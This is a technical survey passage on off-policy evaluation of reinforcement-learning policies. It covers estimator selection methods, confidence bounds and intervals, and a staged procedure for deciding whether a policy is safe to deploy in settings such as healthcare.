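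ICU-Sepsis is still useful for separating the effects of high dimension from other causes of failure. Xie and colleagues tested DualDICE, GenDICE and their own method on it. Their method estimates density ratios by averaging product weights, much as AVG-DICE does, so it needs no saddle-point training.

| | Bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights, normalised | 0.004 | 0.027 |
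| Weighted IS | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| FQE | −0.322 | 0.323 |
| Doubly robust | −0.286 | 0.351 |
| GenDICE | −0.579 | 0.721 |
| DualDICE | −0.759 | 0.759 |

DualDICE makes almost the same large error in every run, so extreme weights in a few unlucky datasets don't explain it. High dimension can't be the cause either, because the states form a finite table. The results table leaves out the 14 of 50 runs in which GenDICE failed to converge. Xie and colleagues point out that both DICE methods estimate a long-run occupancy, while the task has a fixed horizon and the right ratio changes from step to step. The comparison is therefore unfair to DICE, but it shows that density-ratio methods can fail badly simply because the method doesn't match the task.

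Weighted IS also did far better than FQE, the reverse of their usual order in DOPE. The intensive-care results of Yu and colleagues, also from ICU-Sepsis, show the same reversal. A simulator fitted to the data did well there too, with an average error of 0.21, less than half that of FQE. FQE was one of the weaker methods on this task despite its record on simulated robots.

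## Choosing an estimator when the true value is unknown

A benchmark ranks estimators by comparing their estimates with true values. Someone who has only a log can't do that, but still has to choose an estimator, and usually also a network, a learning rate and a time to stop training. In supervised learning, one would set some records aside and keep the settings that best predict their labels, but no record in an OPE log has the target policy's value as a label. Choosing between two estimates therefore means judging which is closer to the unknown value, which is the original problem. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because evaluators help to tune learning algorithms but have hyperparameters that also need tuning.

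For example, Fu and colleagues tuned DOPE's variational power method (VPM) on Cartpole using the true policy values, then kept the same settings for every other task. A practitioner could do the same in a simulator, but would have to trust that settings chosen for Cartpole's five-number states also suit a humanoid's 67-number states. Settings may not carry over even within one task; Che and colleagues suggest retuning AVG-DICE when the discount factor changes.

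Fixed settings also make comparisons harder to interpret. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) uses true values only to compute errors after fitting, which is good practice. But its own method has a separate validation subset, while GenDICE and BestDICE run for 100,000 updates with preset learning rates. If these two baselines do badly, these settings may be partly responsible.

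### Testing a value function on held-out transitions

Held-out transitions do allow a partial test of a value function, because the Bellman equation should hold on them. The temporal-difference (TD) error of a candidate $Q_i$ is

$$\varepsilon_i = Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',a')$$

with $a'$ drawn from the target policy. The obvious rule is to pick the candidate with the smallest mean squared TD error, but this rule can reject the true value function. Suppose a task starts in state A, which pays nothing and leads with equal chance to B or C. B pays 0, C pays 2, and then the task ends. There is no discounting, and half the records start in A.

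| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Mean squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong candidate | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 |

Squaring the TD error adds the variance of the next state's value, and the wrong candidate reduces this variance by giving B and C more similar values. In a deterministic environment the extra term disappears, but the error in the policy value can still be large when the TD errors are small. For example, at $\gamma=0.99$, adding 10 to every value changes each TD error by only 0.1.

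### Bellman tournaments

Tournament methods multiply the TD error by a test function instead of squaring it, then average the result so that the noise cancels. They build the test functions from the candidates. An early method, BVFT, groups state-action pairs by the values that two candidates assign them. According to Liu, Zhao and colleagues, halving BVFT's error bound takes 16 times as much data, and the user has to choose the width of the groups. Their own method, LSTD-Tournament, needs only four times as much. It uses every candidate $Q_j$ as a test function and selects the $Q_i$ whose largest average violation across these tests is smallest. But its guarantee weakens when candidates are nearly identical, as two checkpoints from one training run often are.

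van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, use the differences between candidates instead. With $h_{ij}=Q_i-Q_j$, their pairwise Bellman validation (PBV) computes

$$\text{score}(i,j)=\big|\mathbb{E}_D[h_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i]\big|-\tfrac14\big|\mathbb{E}_D[h_{ij}\,(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)]\big|$$

and selects the candidate whose worst score over all $j$ is lowest. If $Q_j$ happens to be the true value function, $h_{ij}$ is exactly the error in $Q_i$. Nobody knows which $j$ that is, so each candidate has to face all of them, along with a function that is zero everywhere. In the example with A, B and C, the wrong candidate scores 0.145 − 0.036 = 0.109 against the true values, whose own worst score is 0. The tournament therefore picks the right candidate, given enough data.

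The subtracted penalty handles the usual case, in which no candidate is exactly right. Without it, a very bad $Q_j$ could give even the best candidate a high score. The first term grows at most in proportion to the size of $h_{ij}$, while the penalty grows with its square, so very bad comparators lose their influence. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that without the penalty, the selected candidate's error can be any multiple of the best candidate's error.

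With $n$ independent held-out records and $K$ candidates, of which $Q_k$ is the best, the guarantee is

$$\|Q_{\hat\imath}-Q^\pi\|\le\|Q_k-Q^\pi\|+\frac2\kappa\,\|\text{Bellman error of }Q_k\|+\frac C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(12K/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant $\kappa$ measures how strongly the Bellman equation responds, on the logged data, to differences between the candidates and $Q_k$. It must be positive, and with data from another policy it may not be. In the earlier example in which FQE diverged, $\kappa$ is zero if the first state makes up 2 of every 51 records. Every candidate of the form $(\theta, 2\theta)$ then passes equally well.

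The bound is loose even when the data come from the target policy. At $\gamma=0.99$, it allows the selected candidate's error to be up to 29 times the best candidate's, before counting sampling error. A weighted version, IW-PBV, multiplies each record by an estimated density ratio. It needs no condition on $\kappa$, for the same reason that occupancy weighting stabilises FQE, but it requires choosing a ratio estimate.

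### Results against earlier selectors

The experiments use two kinds of candidates. For Hopper, Liu, Zhao and colleagues had produced value functions by running the target policy in simulators with altered gravity or noise. This method controls how wrong each candidate is and avoids FQE's unstable training. For the DOPE policies, van der Laan and colleagues trained 60 versions of FQE, from four network shapes, three learning rates and five stopping times, for each of 220 cases. The cases combine four bodies, five D4RL datasets and eleven target policies. Every selector used the same roughly 3,200 held-out transitions, and the true values were used only after selection.

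These are the mean absolute errors in the policy value. Hopper errors are in units of return, and DOPE errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, candidate simulators | DOPE policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| IW-PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
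| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

PBV's lead over both versions of LSTD-Tournament on the main Hopper cases is statistically clear, though its lead over the plain version under poor coverage is not. On the DOPE policies, the tournaments all do badly and are nearly tied. For comparison, always guessing the midpoint between the best and worst policy could never be wrong by more than 0.5. Removing PBV's penalty helps slightly on these policies but raises the error by 21 per cent on the main Hopper cases.

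The data matter far more than the choice of tournament. When van der Laan and colleagues replaced the D4RL datasets with logs in which each of the eleven policies ran about the same number of trajectories, PBV's error fell from 0.599 to 0.091. The simulated robots were the same, including Ant with its 111-dimensional state, so high dimension alone can't explain the large errors on D4RL data. No selector can return a good estimate if all 60 candidates are poor.

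### Weighting several estimators

These tournaments compare candidates of one kind, so they can't be used to choose between FQE and a density-ratio estimator. *OPERA* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) combines estimates of any kind into a weighted average. The weights $\alpha$ add up to 1 and minimise $\alpha^\top A\,\alpha$, where $A_{ij}$ is the expected product of the errors of estimators $i$ and $j$. If two estimators have uncorrelated errors and mean squared errors of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined mean squared error is 0.8. Weights can be negative, so one estimator can cancel a bias it shares with another.

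Since the true errors are unknown, OPERA estimates $A$ by bootstrapping. It draws many smaller samples of trajectories from the log, reruns every estimator on each sample, and measures how far the results fall from that estimator's estimate on the full log. This captures instability but can miss bias. For example, an estimator that always returned the average logged reward would barely change from sample to sample, so it could receive most of the weight even if it were biased.

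The OPERA paper shows that bootstrap estimates of an estimator's mean squared error can be far too low. With 200 trajectories from a sepsis simulator, the bootstrap put the error of importance sampling at 0.0056 when it was 0.3445, and that of FQE at 0.0011 when it was 0.0077, though it ranked the two correctly. OPERA's theory requires at least one of the estimators it combines to converge to the correct value. With very little data, OPERA did worse than methods that pick a single estimator, because it never fully excludes a bad one.

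OPERA still did well in the main tests. It combined four versions of FQE on six D4RL datasets, and on every dataset its error was lower than that of the version with the smallest bootstrap error. On Hopper's mediocre-policy data, for example, the root mean squared error was 8.5 for OPERA and 12.5 for that version. DualDICE's error there was 369, but Nie and colleagues used it only as a baseline and didn't include it among the estimators OPERA combined. How OPERA would weight a density-ratio estimator in a large state space is therefore an open question.

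### Learning the choice from synthetic problems

Another approach is to learn how to choose an estimator from problems whose true values are known. Felicioni, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2024), in *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning*, generated 250,000 synthetic tasks and measured the error of each estimator on them. They trained a random forest to predict that error from 43 features, such as the number of records, the variance of the rewards and the distance between the two policies. Their method, AutoOPE, selects the estimator with the lowest predicted error for a new task without further training.

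The experiments compared AutoOPE with PAS-IF, which splits the real log in two to imitate the difference between the behaviour and target policies. On the fashion shop's data, the estimator AutoOPE chose had on average 1.8 times the mean squared error of the best estimator, and the one PAS-IF chose had 5.5 times. AutoOPE also had lower regret in 37 of 40 tests built from classification datasets.

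All these tasks involve single decisions, where the density ratio reduces to a ratio of action probabilities. AutoOPE needs the logged probabilities, and its guarantee weakens as real tasks differ more from the synthetic ones, by an amount nobody can measure in advance. Extending it to sequential problems would require synthetic tasks with realistic dynamics, which are much harder to design than realistic single decisions.

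### Checks on a learned density ratio

An evaluator can also test a single learned ratio. Its average over the data should be 1, apart from sampling error, though in tasks that can end early this holds only if the data include a final resting state. On held-out records, its residuals in the flow condition should be small for test functions not used in training. The same procedure should also recover the value of a policy that someone has run.

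In the earlier two-state example, the target policy earns 0.7 per step. The table compares three density ratios, using an indicator of the second state as the test function. The effective sample size is the square of the mean ratio divided by the mean of the squared ratios.

| Ratio in the two states | Average | Flow residual | Effective sample size | Estimated value per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
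| 0.375 and 3.5 (true) | 1 | 0 | 39 per cent | 0.7 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 per cent | 0.2 |
| 3.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.73 | 100 per cent | 0.7 |

A ratio of 1 everywhere passes the first check, but it ignores the target policy and returns the average logged reward for every policy. The check is also uninformative for methods that rescale their ratios to average 1, since these always pass. Rescaling made the dialogue estimates of Jiang and colleagues usable, but it doesn't make a constant ratio informative about the target policy.

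The flow residual shows that the constant ratio is wrong, because the target policy spends 70 per cent of its time in the second state but only 20 per cent of the reweighted data are there. A value function learned by FQE is a good test function to add, since the residual on the true value function equals the error in the policy value. But many wrong ratios can have small residuals on a few test functions, and the residuals become noisy when the ratio is extreme.

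The check against a known value works only if that value differs from the average in the log, because otherwise a constant ratio of 1 will pass again. If several policies collected the log, one can easily run this check by leaving out one policy's records, estimating its value from the rest, and comparing the estimate with the value observed in the omitted records. This tests the estimation procedure but not the ratio estimated for a new target policy, which will be different, and the new policy may be further from the data.

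Effective sample size is useful for detecting high variance but is a poor measure of accuracy. Van der Laan and colleagues discard ratios whose effective sample size is below 5 per cent and cap the rest at 50. In the version of the earlier example where the second state makes up 1 per cent of the data, the true ratio has an effective sample size of 2 per cent, so this rule would discard it and keep a constant ratio of 1.

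### Tournaments for density ratios

van der Laan and colleagues note that researchers have given much less attention to choosing among fitted ratios than among value functions. Their tournament for ratios, A-PBV, measures each candidate's flow residual $L$ on the logarithm of its ratio to every other candidate:

$$\text{score}(a,b)=\Big|L\Big(w_a,\log\frac{w_a}{w_b}\Big)\Big|-\frac{1-\gamma}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\sqrt{w_a}-\sqrt{w_b}\big)^2\Big]$$

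In the two-state example, the constant ratio scores about 1.12 against the true ratio, whose worst score is 0. The guarantee needs no condition like the one on $\kappa$ and no further weights, so choosing a ratio doesn't create another selection problem. But it assumes that the candidates are bounded and differ from one another by no more than a fixed factor. Even with unlimited data, the bound at $\gamma=0.99$ allows the selected ratio's error, measured by the square root of the KL divergence, to be more than 1,100 times the best candidate's. This multiplier grows with the largest factor separating a candidate from the true ratio, which can be very large in a large state space.

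For a direct test, they built 18 Hopper cases in which the log mixes three deterministic policies equally. The true ratio is then a constant of at most 3 on records where the action matches the target policy, and 0 elsewhere. The candidates were 56 versions each of FORE and DualDICE. A-PBV chose more accurate ratios than a version of LSTD-Tournament adapted to ratios, but the chosen ratios were often not very good:

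| Candidates | Root mean squared error of the ratio | Hellinger distance | Reward error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORE | 1.473 | 0.561 | 0.313 |
| DualDICE | 0.684 | 0.516 | 0.267 |
| Both | 1.083 | 0.537 | 0.411 |

The Hellinger distance is the root mean squared difference between the square roots of two ratios. A constant ratio of 1 would have a root mean squared error of at most 1.41 here, slightly lower than that of the selected FORE ratios, though its Hellinger distance would be at least 0.82. A larger pool of candidates is not always safer, since adding the FORE candidates to the DualDICE ones made the final choice worse on all three measures.

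More accurate ratios also did not reliably help IW-PBV choose value functions. On the main Hopper cases, its error was 2.31 with A-PBV's ratios and 1.90 with the less accurate selector's. Both figures use the fifth root of each ratio, which reduces a ratio of 100 to 2.5. Without this step, the error with A-PBV's ratios was 5.50.

No one has directly tested any of these selection methods on density ratios in a large state space, as Hopper's state has only 11 dimensions. The DOPE experiments use A-PBV on Ant, but only to weight the choice of value functions, and the true ratios there are unknown. Replacing A-PBV with the other ratio selector changed the error, averaged over the four bodies, by less than 0.005. A direct test is feasible because a log that mixes deterministic policies gives a known ratio whatever the state's dimension.

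## Deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy

A team may use estimates of policy value to choose a few candidates for a live trial, show that a new policy beats the current one, or certify that harm will stay below a limit. Each use requires different evidence about the estimator.

| Decision | What has to be true | What a benchmark should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist candidates | A good policy is among those chosen | Regret@k, rank correlation |
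| Replace the current policy | The new policy has a higher value | How often a lower bound on the value is too high |
| Certify a limit on harm | The rate of harm is below the limit | How often an upper bound on that rate is too low |

DOPE reports both measures for shortlisting. Its absolute error is somewhat relevant to deciding whether to replace the current policy, but it treats overestimates and underestimates equally, and only overestimates lead to bad policies being approved. DOPE has no measure for certifying a limit on harm.

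### Why a correct ranking cannot certify a policy

Suppose the current policy has a value of 50, any policy with a value below 40 is unsafe, and a team accepts every candidate with an estimated value above 50.

| True value | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | reject |
| 35 | 51 | accept |
| 45 | 57 | accept |
| 55 | 63 | accept |
| 70 | 72 | accept |

The estimator has a rank correlation of 1, a Pearson correlation of 1 and a regret@1 of 0, because every estimate is 30 plus 0.6 times the true value. Yet the team accepts two policies that are worse than the current one, including one worth 35 that is unsafe. If the pool had contained only the two worst candidates, the unsafe policy would have ranked first and been the only one accepted.

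Rank correlation can't detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the values. The example is also realistic, since FQE-D and several robot world models overestimated the worst policies the most.

One possible fix is to compare each candidate's estimate with the estimate for the current policy. If the same formula applied to the current policy, its estimate would be 60, and the team would correctly accept only the two best candidates. However, an estimator is usually more accurate for the policy that collected the data. The estimate for the current policy might therefore be close to 50, and the comparison would not cancel the candidates' overestimates.

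### Bad policies on a good shortlist

Even for shortlisting, the usual metrics leave out the cost of trying bad policies. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, construct two estimators with the same squared error, rank correlation and regret@1. One underrates some good policies and the other overrates some bad ones, so only the latter's shortlist contains bad policies. Their alternative metric treats the shortlist like an investment portfolio:

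$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k=\frac{\text{best value among the top }k-\text{value of the behaviour policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the true values of the top }k}$$

If the behaviour policy has a value of 50, a shortlist of policies with values of 70, 65 and 60 has a ratio of 4.9. Replacing the policy valued at 60 with one valued at 20 lowers the ratio to 0.9 but doesn't change regret@3.

In tests on seven simulated tasks with ten random seeds each, the best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of 70 trials. On the Mountain Car task, marginalized importance sampling with BestDICE density ratios was the best estimator by squared error and regret@1, but it could be the riskiest when the shortlist had more than three policies. High dimensionality does not explain this risk, since a Mountain Car state has only two numbers.

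The new metric is also flawed, because its standard deviation penalises unusually good policies as well as bad ones. A shortlist with values of 52, 51 and 51 has a ratio of 4.2, while one with values of 90, 60 and 55 has a ratio of 2.6, even though every policy on the second list is better than every policy on the first. When the current policy's value is known, a more direct measure of risk would be the worst value on the shortlist, or the total amount by which policies on the shortlist fall below the current policy.

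### Lower bounds from importance sampling

Before replacing the current policy, a team needs a lower bound that the new policy's true value will exceed with high probability. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) build one from ordinary importance sampling in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. They rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and write $X_i$ for the weighted return of trajectory $i$. Standard bounds on an average depend on the largest possible value of $X_i$, which can be extremely large.

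Their solution is to cap each weighted return at a constant $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. With $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$, mean $\bar Y$ and sample variance $s^2$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$V(\pi)\ge\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Raising the cap $c$ discards less real value but enlarges the last term of the bound. Thomas and colleagues choose $c$ using a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound from the rest, because the guarantee requires a cap chosen independently of the data used to compute the bound.

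A test of the bound on Mountain Car used 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

| Method | 95 per cent lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped returns | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

A negative bound is useless here because the value cannot be below 0. The capped bound is not far below the average, and its formula does not include the state's dimension. But the bound still depends on the horizon. In the earlier two-action example with 25 steps, if every trajectory had the maximum return of 1, the capped average at $c=100$ would be 0.14, even with unlimited data. The bound would be valid but too low to justify deployment.

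The method needs independent trajectories and the true action probabilities of the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy never takes an action that the target policy takes half the time, plain importance sampling counts the missing half as zero. Since returns are never negative, this can only lower the bound. Weighted importance sampling doesn't have this safeguard, because dividing by the sum of the weights in effect assigns the missing half the weighted average return of the logged trajectories.

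Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so people use normal approximations instead. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares the strict bound with a t-test and a bootstrap on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns. The strict 95 per cent bound was never too high in 100,000 trials at each sample size. The bootstrap bound was too high about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. The t-test bound was too high less often than that with small samples, but its error rate approached 5 per cent with large ones. Neither approximation guarantees a 5 per cent error rate for every distribution.

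*High Confidence Policy Improvement* calls an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy below a chosen value is at most $\delta$. To achieve this, its algorithm chooses one candidate using a fifth of the data and tests it once on the rest. Testing two policies on the same data could raise the error rate to $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrects the paper's analysis of repeated improvement in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, giving a bound of $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. At $\delta=0.05$, that bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds.

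*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022) uses held-out data to compute a bootstrapped lower bound on a policy's performance during training, then uses that bound to decide when to deploy. Checking many versions of a policy against the same held-out data gives a bad version more chances to pass.

### Intervals from density ratios

Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, avoid products of action ratios by building an interval from the density ratio. Their method gives the $n$ records slightly unequal weights and solves a DICE problem for the reweighted data. The interval contains the values that result from all sufficiently small changes in the weights:

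$$\Big\{\max_{\zeta\ge0}\mathbb{E}_p[\zeta r]\;:\;\zeta\text{ meets the flow condition under }p,\;\;D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\frac{\xi}{n}\Big\}$$

Here $\hat p$ gives every record equal weight, $D$ measures how far $p$ is from $\hat p$, and $\xi$ is 3.84 for a 95 per cent interval. The method finds the ends of the interval by solving two optimisation problems, whereas a bootstrap would need a separate fit for each resample. The method works without knowledge of the behaviour policy.

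The guarantee holds for large samples of independent records and assumes that the test functions in the flow condition can represent $Q^\pi$. When they can't, the estimate can only be too high, by up to twice the largest gap between $Q^\pi$ and its best approximation, so an unsafe policy could look safe to deploy.

In an extreme case, the interval can have zero width and still miss the true value. In the earlier two-state example, where only the second state gives a reward, suppose the constant 1 is the only test function. The ratios then only have to average 1, and the maximisation puts all the weight on the second state. The result is 1 per step for every reweighting of the records, so the interval contains only 1, while the true value is 0.7.

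Dai and colleagues measured how often CoinDICE's intervals contained the true value over 200 repetitions (the hit rate, also called interval coverage). On two small tasks with finite state sets, including the 2,000-state taxi simulation, CoinDICE's intervals were narrower than those based on importance sampling and had hit rates closer to the intended level.

On Reacher, with 25 trajectories of 100 steps, the hit rate was too low even by a lenient measure. Because a neural network may not represent the value function exactly, Dai and colleagues checked whether the intervals contained the median estimate from a large ensemble of networks trained on logged data, rather than the policy's true value. So even a hit rate of 95 per cent would not have shown that the intervals contained the true value. Dai and colleagues attribute the low hit rate to optimisation difficulties, which also affected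 DICE estimates elsewhere. The experiment does not show how the intervals perform when states have more dimensions than Reacher's.

### Intervals from real and simulated trajectories

Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, combine a learned simulator with logged data. Their method for a policy's overall value, DR-PPI, splits the log in two and fits the simulator to one half. It averages simulated returns under the target policy, then corrects that average with the other half:

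$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde J_i+\frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2}\big(\rho_jJ_j-\bar J_j\big)$$

$\tilde J_i$ is a simulated return, $\rho_jJ_j$ is a logged return times its importance weight, and $\bar J_j$ is the average simulated return from the same starting state. The halves then swap roles, and the method averages the two results and puts a normal interval around the average. A bad simulator widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it, provided that the importance weights are correct and the sample is large.

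The table compares 95 per cent intervals from DR-PPI with those from a naive method that adds simulated trajectories to the log as if they were real. The hit rates for DR-PPI come from 50 repetitions, or 25 for HalfCheetah.

| | True value | DR-PPI interval | DR-PPI hit rate | Naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −429 | −2,106 to −188 | 96 per cent | −808 to −754 |
| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | −1.45 to −0.26 | 96 per cent | −0.002 to 0.006 |
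| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 1,821 to 2,103 | 96 per cent | 970 to 1,122 |
| Potassium treatment | 0.746 | 0.29 to 1.48 | 98 per cent | 0.711 to 0.719 |

DR-PPI's intervals have good coverage, but they are wide. They are hardly narrower than those from importance sampling alone, except on the sepsis simulator, where the width falls from 1.58 to 1.19. Mandyam and colleagues also sometimes cap the weights, which introduces a bias that their theory doesn't account for.

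The potassium test uses real hospital records. Its data come from patients who received less than 20 mEq/L, and its target policy comes from patients who received at least 20. The test uses the second group's average outcome as the policy's true value, but doctors may have had reasons to treat those patients differently. Because the two groups' doses don't overlap, it is also doubtful that the data cover the target policy's actions.

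Errors in the behaviour policy quickly reduce the hit rate. In the inventory task, the true policy chooses each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. When Mandyam and colleagues shifted most of these probabilities by 0.01, DR-PPI's hit rate fell from 96 to 90 per cent, and a shift of 0.03 lowered it to 72 per cent. Small errors compound over successive steps, so a shift of 0.01 can change a 20-step weight by a factor of eight or more.

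Their other method, CP-Gen, estimates the value from a particular starting state, such as a patient's condition on admission. It uses conformal prediction, which bases an interval on the errors observed in separate data. These errors are the differences between logged and simulated returns, which the method reweights by action ratios averaged over similar starting states. Its hit rates were between 92 and 98 per cent.

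CP-Gen's guarantee allows for a loss in hit rate that includes a term proportional to $n^{-1/2}\epsilon^{-3d/2}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the state and $\epsilon$ is how close two states must be to count as similar. Halving $\epsilon$ without increasing this term requires 8 times as much data in one dimension and $2^{51}$ times as much in HalfCheetah's 17 dimensions. But the observed hit rate on HalfCheetah was 92 per cent, so the bound is probably far too pessimistic there.

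### A narrow interval as a deployment gate

It is unsafe to approve a policy just because its interval is narrow and lies entirely above the current policy's value, since the interval may miss the new policy's true value. In the PERRY results, the naive method's bootstrap intervals were the narrowest on all four tasks, and all four missed the true value. If the current sepsis policy were worth −0.2, someone relying on the naive interval would approve a replacement worth −0.56. Mandyam and colleagues recommend choosing the narrower of two intervals, but only between DR-PPI and bootstrapped importance sampling, both of which they had found to be valid.

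Failures of this kind also occur without simulated data. In the two-state example, the true value is 0.7, but a density-ratio method that learned a ratio of 1 everywhere would give an interval of about 0.192 to 0.208 with 10,000 independent records. A million records would make the interval a tenth as wide but leave it centered near 0.2, because the width reflects variation between datasets and not bias.

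Steier adds a data check before the decision to deploy. The check estimates coverage from density ratios or leverage scores, which measure how unusual a state-action pair's features are compared with the data. If coverage is poor, a team should report interval estimates and not deploy until it has more data. This is a better rule, but a learned density ratio that is wrongly close to 1 everywhere would make coverage look perfect.

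Even with valid intervals, a team that tests many policies can expect to approve some wrongly. If it approves a policy whenever the lower end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval exceeds the current policy's value, it will approve on average about one in 40 candidates that are exactly as good as the current policy. The current policy's value is often uncertain too. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) computes lower and upper bounds on a policy's reward from logged data. Requiring the new policy's lower bound to exceed the current policy's upper bound allows for uncertainty in both.

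### Why a high expected return is not enough

A policy can have a higher expected return and still be unacceptable. Suppose the current policy always earns 50, while a new one earns 61 in 199 of 200 cases and −100 in the other, which represents a serious injury. The new policy's average is 60.2. Someone who ran it 100 times would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no injury.

A team can apply the bounds to harm by replacing each return with 1 if the trajectory was harmless and 0 if it wasn't. A lower bound of 0.99 on this new return certifies a harm rate below 1 per cent. If the team could run the policy, 299 harmless trials would be enough for 95 per cent confidence. It would need about 20 billion harmless trajectories if it instead used the bound of Thomas and colleagues with the weights from the earlier 25-step example. Importance sampling is therefore rarely a practical way to certify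 that a policy seldom causes harm when that policy is very different from the one that collected the data.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) bounds the variance of returns, and *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) also goes beyond the expected return. Variance is only a rough guide to harm because unexpectedly good outcomes also increase it. If the concern is a constraint, such as a maximum drug dose, it is better to evaluate violations separately, because a large enough benefit can offset violations when both are combined in a single reward.

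None of these bounds covers a change in conditions after the data were collected. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* assumes that the environment stays the same and describes its guarantees as only approximate if it doesn't. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. A hospital with new equipment or different patients faces the same problem, which more old records would not solve.

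### When trials are dangerous

The best argument for relying on off-policy evaluation is that the alternatives may be worse. Yu and colleagues consider it essential where experiments are costly or unsafe, such as in health care. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* makes a similar argument about automatic anaesthesia and the control of artificial limbs, where a bad policy could injure someone. A hospital that refuses to use logged data must either keep its current treatment rule, which may be harmful, or try a new one with less information.

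One argument against relying on off-policy evaluation is that dangerous settings tend to have the least suitable data. Doctors avoid treatments they consider risky, so the logged data contain few examples of their outcomes. Yu and colleagues point out that even when the behaviour policy could reach every relevant state, a finite dataset may not contain them all. Kiyohara and colleagues argue that off-policy estimates are too error-prone to be the only basis for choosing a policy. They recommend using the estimates to eliminate harmful candidates, then testing the rest in live experiments.

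Off-policy evaluation seems hard to justify as the basis for final approval, because a severe harm that is missing from the data can't affect the estimate. It is easier to justify for screening out policies that should never reach a patient. But an estimator that overrates poor policies can let them through, so passing the screen should not count as evidence of safety.

### From an estimate to a staged release

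A reasonable procedure starts by checking coverage, which means comparing the new policy's actions with the logged ones. The team should look separately at the rare situations where a mistake would be most serious, because an average over all records can hide a complete lack of data about, for example, patients with kidney failure. If an important action is missing from the logs, the team should restrict the policy or collect more data.

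The next step is to test the estimators on a simulator with the same horizon, amount of data and kind of behaviour policy as the real problem. The test should include deliberately harmful policies and count how often each method approves one. Fifty trials are too few, since a method with no false approvals in 50 independent trials could still have a false approval rate of almost 6 per cent. The simulator should also reproduce suspected problems with the real data, such as unrecorded causes or missing action probabilities.

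On the real log, it helps to compare methods that fail for different reasons, such as importance sampling, FQE and a DICE method. If they disagree about whether the new policy is better, the team should find out why before going further. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the methods use the same log.

The team should set the acceptance threshold before seeing the results and compare it with a lower bound on the policy's value, computed from held-out data, rather than with the estimate. If there is a separate limit on harm, the team should also compute a bound on harm. A policy that passes should proceed only to a limited trial.

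Changing the policy gradually makes the evidence much easier to obtain. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* defines a mixed policy that weights the new policy's action probabilities by $\alpha$ and the old policy's by $1-\alpha$. In the 25-step example, the mean squared importance weight is 235,000 for the new policy but only 1.17 for a mixture with $\alpha=0.1$. Certifying a harm rate below 1 per cent would then take about 20,000 harmless trajectories instead of 20 billion. Data collected under this mixture would also help to evaluate one with $\alpha=0.5$, lowering its mean squared weight from 41 to 12. However, when switching between two treatment plans is itself dangerous, mixing is unsuitable and it is better to give the complete new policy to a few closely supervised patients.

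Each stage needs a stopping rule set in advance. One simple rule for a stage of 300 cases is to stop at the second serious harm. If the cases are independent, this rule would stop a policy with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent about 4 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 per cent about 80 per cent of the time. A policy with a rate of 5 per cent would almost certainly trigger the rule, after about 40 cases on average. When harm takes weeks to appear, the team has to wait for those outcomes before expanding the trial, or the rule will be triggered too late.
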